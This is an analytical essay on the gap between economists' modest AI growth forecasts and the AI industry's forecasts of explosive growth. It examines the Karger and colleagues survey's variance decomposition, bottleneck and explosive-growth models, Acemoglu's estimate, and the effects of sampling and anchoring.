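The AI experts' shares for 2025–2029 are similar, at 14.3% for disagreement about growth within a scenario and 0.5% for disagreement about probabilities. For 2045–2049, the share for disagreement about growth within a scenario rises to 31.1%.

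A social media summary of these results, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), overstates how much economists disagree about AI capabilities. It attributes 5.2% of the variance to this disagreement, but nearly all of that 5.2% is the economists' own uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and only 0.3% is disagreement between them.

Economists disagree about AI despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, while another quarter gave it 20% or more. They disagreed even more about the slow scenario, which a quarter gave a chance of 16.8% or less and another quarter gave 60% or more.

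### Why the size of the gap matters

With only two scenarios, the between-scenario variance simplifies to

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta^2$$

where p is the average probability of the rapid scenario and Δ is the gap in average growth between the rapid scenario and the other one. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, and their medians for 2025–2029 imply a gap of about one percentage point. The result is 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or 0.12. The total variance is 1.494², or 2.23, so the choice of scenario accounts for about 5% of it, as in the published results.

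The part that comes from disagreement about AI has a similar form:

$$\operatorname{Var}(p_i)\,\Delta^2$$

where p_i is the probability that forecaster i gives the rapid scenario. If the gap is small, this part is small too, however much people disagree about AI.

If a group gave the rapid scenario the same 14% chance but expected it to raise growth by 20 points, the between-scenario variance would be 0.14 × 0.86 × 20², or about 48. If the within-scenario variance stayed the same, differences between scenarios would account for 96% of the total variance. People who expect such a boom would probably be less sure of its size, but even with a standard deviation of 10 points in the rapid scenario, the share would be about 75%.

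The part due to disagreement about AI would grow 400-fold. The published 0.3% implies that economists' probabilities for the rapid scenario have a standard deviation of eight or nine percentage points. If that spread and the disagreement about growth within scenarios stayed the same, disagreement about AI would outweigh disagreement about growth within scenarios once the gap passed about seven points.

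The shares therefore describe people who expect a small gap. They don't show why economists disagree with forecasters who expect explosive growth, since the two groups may expect gaps of very different sizes. The next table shows average growth forecasts for four invented people, all of whom expect 2.3% growth without rapid progress.

| | Rapid progress adds 1 point | Rapid progress adds 20 points |
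|---|---|---|
| 14% chance of rapid progress | 2.4% | 5.1% |
| 70% chance of rapid progress | 3.0% | 16.3% |

The top left forecast resembles the economists', and the bottom right one is closer to Amodei's. An economist who adopted only the insider's probability would raise the forecast by about half a point, while one who adopted only the insider's view of the economic effects would raise it by nearly three points. Most of the 14-point difference appears only when both beliefs change, so it can't be divided neatly into a part about AI and a part about economics.

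Cunningham's explanation would fit a dispute between the two people in the right-hand column, who agree that rapid progress would cause a boom but disagree about whether that progress will happen. Karger and colleagues' explanation fits the economists they surveyed. The economists must disagree with the industry's most bullish forecasters about more than the probability of the rapid scenario, because the median economist expected growth of no more than 3.5% even if that scenario came true. These conditional forecasts are stronger evidence against Cunningham's explanation than the variance shares are, provided that both sides have the same AI in mind.

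### What counts as the same scenario

Respondents may not picture the same AI when they consider the same scenario. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios combine progress in research, programming, robotics and other fields. In the rapid scenario, one respondent might imagine excellent software but clumsy robots, while another imagines that both are excellent. If their growth forecasts differ as a result, the calculation counts this as disagreement about economics.

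The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one respondent may expect AI that barely meets its description while another expects AI far beyond it. Karger and colleagues think such differences had a limited effect, because respondents' written explanations were broadly consistent. Those who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. But the researchers accept that their sample and scenarios may miss the most extreme views about AI, the ones most relevant to the dispute with the industry.

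Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about AI. Economists differed widely on which of the two was more likely, but the calculation treats the resulting differences in growth forecasts as disagreement within a scenario. The effect is small because the economists' median forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points. Counting it as disagreement about AI would probably move about 1% of the total variance from economics to AI, which would not overturn the result for this sample.

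The problem is more serious for the late 2040s, because the scenarios end in 2030. Bayesian Investor, the superforecaster who wrote *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), took part in both this survey and LEAP. In LEAP's February 2026 round, Bayesian Investor gave the rapid scenario a 49% chance and the slow scenario 3%, and forecast American growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. The median superforecaster in the main study expected 2.5% for the late 2040s.

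Most of this difference has little to do with which scenario comes true by 2030. Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s after either moderate or rapid progress, perhaps a couple of years later in the moderate case. In the variance decomposition, the disagreement with the median superforecaster would count as mainly economic, although much of it may be about what AI will be able to do in 2040. This kind of mislabelling could also explain some of the rise in the AI experts' within-scenario disagreement between the two periods, but people also disagree more about the economy when they look further ahead.

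Bayesian Investor also doubts that progress in AI can be separated from its adoption over periods longer than ten years. If AI can create and largely run new companies, its abilities affect how quickly businesses adopt it. Two people could then agree about how firms adopted electricity but disagree about how they will adopt AI, because they expect AI to be capable of different things. For the years up to 2030, however, Bayesian Investor finds it plausible that forecasters disagree mostly about adoption, which is close to what Karger and colleagues conclude.

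### Capped and discarded forecasts

The 10% cap on the pooled distributions also applies to the variance, which limits what the decomposition can show about very high forecasts. A forecast of 23%, for example, counts as 10%. If growth outside the rapid scenario is about 2.3%, the largest possible gap between the rapid scenario and the others is less than eight points. A group that expected a 20-point gap would have a between-scenario variance of about 7 in this calculation, instead of 48.

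The researchers also discarded some answers as incoherent. They used each respondent's fitted curves for the rapid scenario and the unconditional forecast to calculate the implied forecast for the combined slow and moderate scenario. In the discarded answers, the fitted unconditional curve was too narrow to contain the other forecasts, which gave the combined scenario an impossible negative variance.

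An answer can fail this test even if the respondent's beliefs are coherent. Suppose someone gives the rapid scenario an 8% chance and expects 10% growth in it. Otherwise they expect 2.5%, with a standard deviation of one point. Their unconditional 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles would be about 1.3%, 2.6% and 4.5%, because the boom is too unlikely to affect the 90th percentile much. A normal curve fitted to these figures has a variance of about 1.6. But the gap between the scenarios alone requires a variance of

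$$0.08 \times 0.92 \times 7.5^2 \approx 4.1$$

The method would discard this person's answers, although nothing is wrong with them. It is most likely to discard the answers of people who see a small chance of a very large boom, and those answers would have raised the between-scenario share.

The researchers discarded 7% of the economists' answers on GDP growth for 2025–2029 and 16% for 2045–2049. They discarded 22% and 13% of the AI experts' answers, and about 40% of the public's in both periods. These figures don't show how many of the discarded answers came from people who expected a large gap. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the fitted curves, rather than the respondents, may have caused some of the incoherence.

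The AI experts' results suggest that the effect could matter. Their median forecasts for 2045–2049 imply a gap of about two points between the rapid scenario and the others, but their between-scenario variance implies only about 1.2 points. Part of the difference probably comes from the cap, the discarded answers, and the lower weight that the calculation gives to experts who thought rapid progress unlikely.

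### Do higher expectations for AI lead to higher growth forecasts?

LEAP's February 2026 survey provides another test of the two explanations. Its respondents generally thought rapid AI progress was more likely than respondents in the main study did. If beliefs about AI drove the growth forecasts, LEAP's growth forecasts should have been higher too. The table compares the medians from the two surveys.

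| Group | Chance of rapid scenario, main study | Chance of rapid scenario, LEAP | Growth 2025–2029, main study | Growth 2025–2029, LEAP | Growth 2045–2049, main study | Growth 2045–2049, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| AI experts | 15% | 23% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Public | 19% | 20% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

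Only the economists' forecast for the late 2040s was clearly higher in LEAP. That fits Karger and colleagues' conclusion, but it is weak evidence against Cunningham's. For an economist who expects a one-point gap, a ten-point rise in the chance of rapid progress should add only 0.1 points to the forecast. Rounding or a slightly different sample could easily hide such a small increase. The two samples also differ, so the comparison doesn't show how anyone's views changed.

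The economists' upper percentiles moved more than their medians. Their unconditional 90th-percentile growth forecast for 2025–2029 was 4.0% in the main study and 5.0% in LEAP. Someone who becomes more confident about AI may at first see a greater chance of a boom but still expect ordinary growth.

LEAP's computer scientists provide clearer evidence of a disagreement about economics. They gave the rapid scenario a median chance of 15%, while economists in the same survey gave it 20%. Yet the computer scientists forecast faster growth for 2025–2029 (3.0% versus 2.5%), and the difference was larger in the rapid scenario (5.0% versus 3.0%). The computer scientists must have expected a given level of progress to have larger economic effects, or imagined more capable AI when they read the same description.

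The central forecast for a world with rapid progress had changed little by the summer of 2026. In February, the median forecast among all of LEAP's experts was 5.0% growth in the United States in 2045–2049, with a 90th percentile of 8.6%. From June 16 to July 7, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about growth in advanced economies in 2050. The median expert again expected 5% after rapid progress, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. The increase from 8.6% to 10% may reflect growing expectations of a boom, but growth in a single year can also vary more than a five-year average.

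## Why economists expect modest growth, and the replies

In the study by Karger and colleagues, the most common themes in respondents' written explanations of their GDP forecasts were productivity gains from AI, past growth rates, slow adoption, economic and political headwinds, possible extreme outcomes from rapid progress, and an ageing workforce. The study gives no counts for these themes. All the groups gave broadly similar reasons, though superforecasters relied most on past growth, and people with low forecasts wrote more about headwinds.

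### No advanced economy has grown this fast

Some economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Chad Jones (2025) points out that US income per person has grown steadily at about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, and growth never sped up for long. Jones also raises the possibility that these inventions only kept growth from slowing, and that AI will do the same.

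In *The Great Inflection?*, an Asterisk debate about explosive growth, Tamay Besiroglu replies that accelerations on this scale are something of a norm over a longer span of history. Growth is much faster now than before the industrial revolution, and farming societies probably grew faster than the hunter-gatherers before them.

Simple arithmetic supports the claim about the industrial revolution. American income per person was about $5,000 in 1880, in today's money. If incomes had also grown by 2% a year over the previous 300 years, people in 1580 would have lived on

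$$\frac{5{,}000}{1.02^{300}} \approx 13$$

dollars a year, which is too little to survive on. Growth must have been far slower for most of history. But that acceleration took generations, and the AI industry's most bullish forecasters expect the next one within a few years. An economist can accept Besiroglu's history and still doubt that growth will pass 10% by 2050.

Besiroglu also replies that poorer countries have many times achieved double-digit growth while catching up with richer ones. Economists usually discount these cases because such countries can copy existing technology. But the cases still show that an economy can build factories, roads and power stations fast enough for output to grow by 10% a year. A rich country would also need new ideas at that pace, so the precedent supports the argument only if AI can supply them.

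### Slow adoption

According to Jones, electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. One economist in the survey also compared AI with electricity, and expected AI to spread faster but still too slowly for dramatic changes within five years. Firms have to reorganise their work before they benefit from a new technology, and regulation can delay them.

The longer AI's gains take to arrive, the less they add to annual growth. Suppose AI eventually makes the economy 50% larger than it would otherwise have been. That gain would add about 4.1 percentage points to annual growth if it arrived over ten years, 1.4 points over 30 years, and 0.8 points over 50 years.

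Growth may return to its old rate once AI has been widely adopted. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it. The dynamo kept leading to further inventions, and the microscope made research itself more productive, so their effects on growth lasted longer. An economist in the survey expected AI to resemble the light bulb, and noted that if adoption was fastest in 2040–2045, growth in 2045–2050 would be much lower.

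Evidence from the current boom is consistent with a long delay. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Adding the related rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. Furman believes AI is also starting to raise productivity, but describes the signs as small and debatable. These figures would also fit a technology that never does much for growth, so they don't show how large the eventual gain will be.

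There are two replies to the argument from slow adoption. The first is that AI needs less new equipment than electricity did. A factory had to install motors and rearrange its machines, whereas an office can use AI over the internet. Some economists in the survey made this point. The second is that more capable AI could do much of the reorganising, since redesigning a business process is cognitive work. The case for fast adoption is harder to make for robots, because someone has to manufacture them.

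The second reply is that slow adoption only postpones the gains. Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and argues that a change can be very large even if it takes 30 years. Slow adoption is therefore a better reason to expect ordinary growth before 2030 than to expect it in the late 2040s.

### Tasks that AI can't speed up

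Many products depend on a chain of tasks, and failure at one can spoil the rest. Jones calls these tasks weak links and gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost because of a faulty seal. If AI speeds up some tasks in the chain, the others become the bottleneck.

Imagine an economy with 100 workers, half of whom do task A and half task B. Each worker completes one unit a year, and every finished product needs one unit of each task, so the economy makes 50 products a year. AI then makes task A nearly free. If the A workers can't learn task B, the economy still makes 50 products, however much of A it has. If they all switch to B, output doubles to 100, but further improvements in AI's performance of task A will add nothing.

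This example assumes fixed proportions. In other cases people can use more of A and less of B, as when a patient consults a cheap AI system several times and sees a doctor once. Economists describe how easily one thing replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula for output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}B^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

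where A, B and Y all start at 1. The table shows output after AI multiplies A by 100.

| How easily A replaces B | Output if B stays the same | Output if B doubles | Is there a limit as A keeps growing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 1 | 2 | yes, 1 or 2 |
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 1.98 | 3.9 | yes, 2 or 4 |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 10 | 14 | no |
| Perfectly (σ infinite) | 50.5 | 51 | no |

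With the same AI and the same share of automated tasks, output can stay flat or rise fiftyfold, depending on σ. Someone who expects σ to be well below 1 will forecast a modest gain. If AI doubled output over 25 years, annual growth would be about 2.8 percentage points higher during that period and then fall back.

Spending patterns lead to the same result. A sector's contribution to growth is roughly its productivity growth multiplied by its share of total spending. If the A half of the economy improves by 50% a year and the B half by 1%, overall growth starts at 25.5%. But when σ is below 1, the share of spending that goes to A shrinks as A gets cheaper. Growth falls to 5.9% when A's share reaches 10%, and to about 2% when its share reaches 2%. Computers seem to fit this pattern. They have become vastly cheaper and more powerful since 1985, but Jones's chart shows that the income they generate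 has stayed at roughly 2–3% of American GDP.

One reply is that AI will eventually do task B too. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions and workers can switch freely between them, automating a share s of tasks multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − s). The limit is 2 times for half of all tasks, 10 times for 90% and 100 times for 99%. The bottleneck argument therefore depends on a substantial share of work remaining unautomated for a long time.

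Jones and Christopher Tonetti used a model of weak links to estimate how AI will affect the American economy. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, their paper suggests that AI will make output 4% higher by 2040, only about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. The article objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI, since a growth economist would have recognized its building blocks ten years ago.

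The same paper includes a much faster scenario, in which improvements like those in computer chips spread to everything and growth reaches 13% by 2040. The superforecaster Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), mainly because automation could happen sooner than Jones assumes. A model with bottlenecks can thus produce double-digit growth if automation is fast enough, so part of this dispute is about what AI will be able to do.

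In the GATE model, automating 30% of tasks may be enough for 20% annual growth. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* estimates that growth above 30% requires automating close to 50–70% of tasks. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, automating 30% of them could raise output by at most 43%, which is about two years of growth at 20%. GATE's result therefore requires easier substitution between tasks, continued automation or another source of growth.

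### Energy, chips and construction

Some bottlenecks are physical. Economists in the Karger study pointed out that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and that supplies of energy and chips are limited. Even if AI could do every job, there might not be enough hardware to run it.

*The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics* estimates how quickly a fully automated economy could get past these limits. It models each industry separately and keeps consumption fixed, so that people don't get poorer while the economy invests. The industries that make machines and other capital goods are now a small part of American production and would have to expand first, so energy production couldn't double within two years of full automation, but it could within about four.

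Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. If energy use roughly tracks the size of the economy, physical limits would delay explosive growth by a few years but still allow growth well above 10%. But the estimate assumes full automation, so it isn't a reply to economists who doubt that robots will replace most manual work.

Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* describes robotics as the vaguest part of the case for explosive growth, because most jobs require action in the physical world. Supporters expect human-level AI to speed up robotics research enormously. That will work if a shortage of intelligence is holding robotics back, but researchers may also need many slow experiments with real machines.

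### Ageing, trade conflict and politics

Economists also mentioned forces that would slow growth with or without AI, such as an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars, climate change and political instability. One economist thought AI would add about two percentage points to growth by 2030 but that such pressures would partly offset this, and forecast growth of 4%.

The effect of ageing is fairly easy to estimate. If labour has a weight of 0.7 in production and ageing turns workforce growth of 0.5% a year into a decline of 0.5%, GDP growth falls by 0.7 percentage points. This could explain why someone forecasts 2% instead of 2.7%, but not why they forecast 3.5% instead of 30%. The size of the workforce would also matter less if AI replaced workers.

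A political reaction could do much more damage. One economist assumed that no American government could sustain unemployment above 15–20%, and expected policymakers to protect jobs or provide incomes that don't depend on work. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, unemployment comes close to that range by 2030, reaching nearly 12% overall, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), and almost one in five among cognitive workers. Strict limits on automation could prevent a boom, but a country that adopted them would risk falling behind its rivals.

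Some economists also worried that there would be too few buyers. If the gains go mainly to rich people who save much of their income, demand may not keep up with what AI can produce. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford's stronger argument that mass automation must eventually shrink the economy because workers are also customers.

But demand doesn't have to come from wages. Businesses can buy machines, governments can buy weapons or build infrastructure, and taxes can move income to people without jobs. When the American economy grew at a record rate during the Second World War, the government bought much of the extra output. Ford's outcome requires both businesses and governments to leave a large part of the economy's capacity idle.

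One economist saw at least a 10% risk of catastrophe by 2050, so entered −100% as the 10th percentile while giving 20% growth as the best case. Such fears widen the range of forecasts but have little effect on a median unless the forecaster thinks catastrophe is quite likely.

### Gains that GDP doesn't record

AI could also improve people's lives without adding much to GDP. One economist pointed out that many uses of ChatGPT involve no payment, and that cheaper medical diagnoses could reduce the recorded value of healthcare. Firms also spend money on retraining staff and redesigning work, which official statistics don't count as investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are making these changes and too high once they benefit from them, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

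The J-curve seems to have only a small effect on the forecasts. One economist said that total factor productivity (TFP) has historically grown about 0.45 times as fast as output per hour, and expected the ratio to be 0.40 until 2030 and 0.50 by 2050. If output per hour grows by 2.5% a year, a change of 0.05 in the ratio changes TFP growth by about 0.1 percentage points.

Free services could hide more growth from official statistics. If true growth were 10% a year and statisticians recorded only 3.5%, actual output after ten years would be 84% higher than the official figure. Errors that large are hard to rule out in a world transformed by AI, though they would be far bigger than anything the J-curve implies. An economist who expects them is making a different prediction from one who expects AI to change little, even if both forecast recorded growth of 3.5%.

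Some of the people with the highest forecasts doubted the measure for other reasons. They asked whether production in space would count towards American GDP, or whether the United States would still exist.

### The case for explosive growth

The argument for explosive growth has three premises. Tom Davidson's 2021 report and the later paper by Erdil and Besiroglu both develop it.

The first premise is that AI and robots can replace human labour in most or all tasks. If they can't, the remaining tasks may become bottlenecks, as in the example of A and B.

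The second premise is that an economy can accumulate this new kind of labour by investing. Today a firm can buy more machines, but the number of workers grows slowly. With the usual weight of 0.3 on capital, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 23%. If investment can also produce AI workers, the economy can double both and so double its output. It can then invest part of the extra output and repeat the process.

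In the simplest version, where AI and machines do everything, the growth rate is

$$g = s\,y - \delta$$

where s is the share of output that the economy invests, y is the yearly output from each dollar of capital, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. If the economy invests 40% of output, each dollar of capital yields 50 cents a year and 5% of capital wears out, growth is 15%. This requires no further technical progress at all.

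These figures are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If a dollar of capital yields 33 cents, growth falls to about 8%. If the yield stays at 50 cents but 20% of the capital wears out each year, as it might if much of it were computer hardware, growth falls to zero. Replacing labour removes an important limit on growth, but to grow by 30% a year the economy also needs productive and durable machines.

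The third premise is that automated research feeds back into growth. Better technology raises output, which pays for more AI systems to do research, and they improve the technology further. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose technology takes ten years to double, and output and research effort double with it. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next will arrive in about 7.5 years and the one after that in about 5.6. If each takes three times as much, the next will arrive in about 15 years, and progress will slow.

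In the first case, the doubling times add up to

$$10 + 7.5 + 5.6 + \dots = \frac{10}{1 - 0.75} = 40$$

so technology would become infinitely advanced after 40 years. That is impossible, so something outside the model must eventually stop the acceleration. The model can't show whether that happens at 10% growth or at 100%.

Jones presents evidence that ideas get harder to find. Computer chips improved at a steady 35% a year for decades, but only because the research effort behind them kept rising. The whole economy has needed more and more research to keep growing by 2% a year. AI could supply that research in huge quantities, and Jones sees substantial potential for it to raise growth over the next 25 years. Even so, ideas could become harder to find so quickly that automated research only stops growth from falling.

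Economists also have reason to be cautious about the models themselves. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* recounts that economists developed models of this type in the 1980s to explain why rich countries keep growing at a fairly consistent rate. The economist Matt Clancy, who argues against Besiroglu in the Asterisk debate, warns that simplifications that are harmless in a model's original setting may cause trouble elsewhere. His warning applies equally to economists who predict slow growth from a model of past automation.

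Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed objections like these before giving even odds of explosive growth by 2100, assuming AI can broadly replace human labour. They also describe a route to such growth that assumes less than the full argument, in which growth is very fast only while automation is spreading. Even odds by 2100 is a much weaker claim than a prediction of 30% growth in the 2030s. Someone could accept those odds but expect ordinary growth for the next 50 years because they think AI is unlikely to replace human labour broadly before 2080.

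### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so much lower

Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 percentage points a year is less than a hundredth of the growth rates in these models. His formula multiplies four numbers. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares his values for them with those of Aghion and Bunel and those in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, extreme |
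|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Share of those that firms automate | 23% | 50% | 60% |
| Cost saving in each | 27% | 40% | 55% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 60% |
| Resulting TFP gain | 0.66% over ten years | 6.8% over ten years | 13.4% over six years |

(Acemoglu's total is 0.71% with a labour share of 57%. For Korinek and colleagues, the formula uses the logarithm of the fall in costs, 0.8, instead of 55%.)

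Aghion and Bunel's result is much higher than Acemoglu's because their first three inputs are 3, 2.2 and 1.5 times as high as his. The largest difference is in how many tasks AI can affect, and better AI could change Acemoglu's figure. But this formula can't forecast explosive growth, even with higher inputs. If AI affected every task, firms automated all of them and labour costs fell to zero, a labour share of 57% would give a gain of 57%, or 4.6% a year over ten years.

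The formula is too simple for changes of that size, but the calculation shows what it leaves out. It counts the saving from each task once, without letting firms reinvest the gains in more AI workers or letting automated research make the next round of savings larger. Reinvestment and automated research are the second and third premises of the case for explosive growth, and they separate Acemoglu's approach from Davidson's more than any estimate of the number of exposed tasks does.

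Korinek and colleagues' results show how much these additions can contribute. Axios reports that GDP in 2030 is 32% larger in their extreme scenario than it would be without AI, more than twice the TFP gain of 13.4%. Unemployment rises in that scenario, so extra labour can't explain the difference, and investment must supply much of it. GDP also rises more than twice as much as TFP in their "substantial" scenario, where AI does 12% of tasks, with gains of 8.3% and 3.1% respectively.

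### Moll and Imas against the AI industry

In September 2026 Moll and Imas argued against expecting double-digit growth, while accepting much of what AI developers say about the technology. They show that in a standard textbook model, an explosion in AI's capabilities can produce very fast growth. Their baseline is 4–5% growth for the next 10–15 years, but they call the uncertainty around it enormous and say they aren't making a forecast.

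They argue that double-digit growth would need five things to happen together:

- automation spreads quickly through the whole economy
- people keep spending heavily on the products that AI makes cheap
- firms invest, and someone buys the output
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value
- automated research makes technology advance explosively

The first three conditions correspond to slow adoption, bottlenecks and weak demand. Requiring all five makes the outcome seem unlikely even if each is fairly probable. If the conditions were independent and each had a 70% chance, the chance of all five would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. At 90% each, it would be about 59%.

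However, the conditions are unlikely to be independent. AI that can quickly automate the whole economy can probably automate research too, and firms will invest more when automation is profitable. Double-digit growth may not need the fifth condition, because investment alone can produce 15% growth in the simple model of a fully automated economy. Moll and Imas could answer that full automation is a very demanding condition, in which case their argument would depend mostly on the first two items in their list.

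They also recommend thinking about how much richer people will be instead of how fast the economy will grow. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, and one that becomes ten times as large in the same period grows by 16.6% a year. At the 10–15% growth Amodei forecasts, the American economy would be between four and eight times as large after 15 years. Douglas's yearly doublings would make it about 1,000 times as large after ten years.

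The exercise shows how large these claims are, but not that they are wrong. American income per person is now about 16 times what it was in 1880, and few people at the time could have pictured that either.

Others in the industry have made forecasts at least as bold as Amodei's. Musk has predicted double-digit growth within 12–18 months. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told officials at the International Monetary Fund's October 2026 meetings that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, up from a little over $30 trillion, according to 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026). To reach that level, GDP would have to grow nearly 10% a year for four years, if both figures are adjusted for inflation.

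Clark's figure came from an internal company model and assumed that the technology keeps improving. The figure is close to the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. If GDP grew by 2% a year without AI and AI made it 32% larger, it would be about 43% above its current level after four years, or roughly $43–44 trillion. Clark acknowledged that the number sounded wildly exaggerated and said such growth would need new industries and inventions. His figure is one possible outcome, and the company's economists also published two much milder scenarios.

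Moll and Imas suggest that AI developers see very fast change around them and extrapolate it to the rest of the economy. They also mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant mathematics. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Clark spoke, so it had a financial interest in high expectations. But economists also extrapolate from 150 years of steady growth. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that these starting beliefs may explain why the two groups still disagree widely even when they have incentives to find common ground.

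The two sides disagree less about the distant future. Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, so their position is compatible with Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of even odds of explosive growth this century.

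## How the questions and the sample affect the answers

Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, far below the 10–15% that Amodei considers possible. The economists had reasons for their caution, but the figure also depends on who took part and how the researchers asked the questions. This matters because, according to Marginal Revolution, the study is likely to remain "the best set of estimates we have" for some time.

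### Who took part

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them (3%) completed the survey. The researchers then removed 26 who did not meet the criteria for their group, such as having a doctorate in economics or a related field. Response rates were much higher in the other groups, where 38 of 54 superforecasters (70%) and 401 of 1,395 members of the public (29%) took part. The researchers knew most of the superforecasters they contacted from earlier projects.

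The economists who answered differed from those invited in several ways, so the low response rate may have skewed the results.

| Economists | Took part | Invited |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 years' experience | 26% | 57% |
| Based in North America | 35% | 55% |
| Based in Europe | 60% | 41% |
| At least one article in a top-five journal | 37% | 56% |
| More than 10,000 citations | 10% | 26% |
| Works on the economics of AI | 35% | 22% |
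| Well known | 3% | 11% |

For the well-known group, the researchers invited every living Nobel laureate in economics, everyone who had served on the Clark Center's American panel, and 200 of the highest-ranked authors at American institutions, and two of those invited took part.

To make up for some of these differences, the researchers gave more weight to experienced economists and to those in North America. This left the unconditional median growth forecast at 2.5% for both periods. In the rapid scenario, it lowered the median from 3.5% to 3.3% for the late 2020s and from 4.0% to 3.5% for the late 2040s. The underrepresented economists were apparently a little more cautious about growth. But they expected more people to stop working in the rapid scenario, since weighting lowered the forecast for labour force participation in 2050 from 58% to 55%.

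Weighting can't correct for a trait that nobody has measured. Because the sample was so small, the researchers weighted only by experience and location. They couldn't weight by views about AI because they didn't know what the people who declined thought. Suppose 20% of economists expect explosive growth, and 1% of that group answers the survey, compared with 4% of the rest. Only about 6% of respondents will then expect explosive growth. If the two groups have similar experience and live in the same places, weighting won't change that share.

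How much selection would it take to move the median to 10%? Suppose a share m of the profession never answers surveys like this one, and all of these people expect growth of at least 10% in the rapid scenario. If s is the share of actual respondents who expect that much, the true median reaches 10% when

$$m + (1-m)\,s = 0.5$$

At most a quarter of the economists forecast more than 4.5% for the late 2040s in that scenario, so s is below 25% and m has to be between a third and a half. It seems unlikely that so large a share of the profession holds this view but did not take part. Prominent economists do answer the Clark Center's much shorter polls. In late 2025, only two of them gave figures for the effect, and neither figure was above 1.3 percentage points.

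The estimated chance of very fast growth is easier to distort by leaving economists out of the sample. If the missing economists made up only 5% of the profession, and each saw a 50% chance of growth above 10%, including them would raise the pooled probability for the late 2040s from 5.0% to about 7.3% but barely change the median.

Selection is a more serious problem for the AI experts. The researchers listed 2,209 people at AI companies, including some duplicates, and 30 of them, or about 1.4%, completed the survey. Bayesian Investor, the superforecaster who took part in the study, had expected the experts' growth forecasts for 2050 to be five or ten times as high. He suspects that the employees who saw the least impact from AI were the most willing to take time away from work.

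The bias could also run the other way, since people who think AI will transform the economy may be more willing to spend a day answering questions about it. But $100 an hour probably matters less to a senior engineer at a leading AI company than to most academics, and the busiest engineers may also expect the fastest growth. A quarter of the AI experts who answered forecast at least 10% growth for the late 2040s in the rapid scenario. By the formula above, the median would reach 10% if a third of the experts they represent would have forecast at least that much but didn't take part, which is plausible given how few answered. The researchers didn't weight this group, and they warn that its results describe the people recruited, not AI experts in general.

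### Past growth rates on the screen

While forecasting GDP growth, respondents saw a chart of past five-year averages, which ended at 2.4%. The instructions also explained annualized growth using example rates of 2.5% and 2.9%. People's estimates often stay too close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Karger and colleagues name anchoring as one possible reason the forecasts are so far below those of some people in the AI industry.

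The researchers didn't survey a comparison group without the chart, so the size of the effect is unknown. A simple model shows how large it would have to be. Suppose each forecast F is a mixture of the historical rate H and the growth rate B that the person would otherwise have given:

$$F = wH + (1-w)B, \quad \text{so} \quad B = \frac{F - wH}{1-w}$$

Here w is the weight of the anchor, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the person copies the historical rate). The table applies this to the rapid-scenario medians for the late 2040s, with H at 2.39%.

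| Weight of the anchor | Economists (reported 3.5%) | AI experts (reported 5.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 4.6% | 8.2% |
| 75% | 6.8% | 14% |

If the economists actually believed in 10% growth, the anchor would need a weight of about 85% in their answers. For 30% growth it would need 96%, so they would have had to ignore their own views almost completely. Moderate anchoring could still hide a belief in growth of 4–5%, the range that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline.

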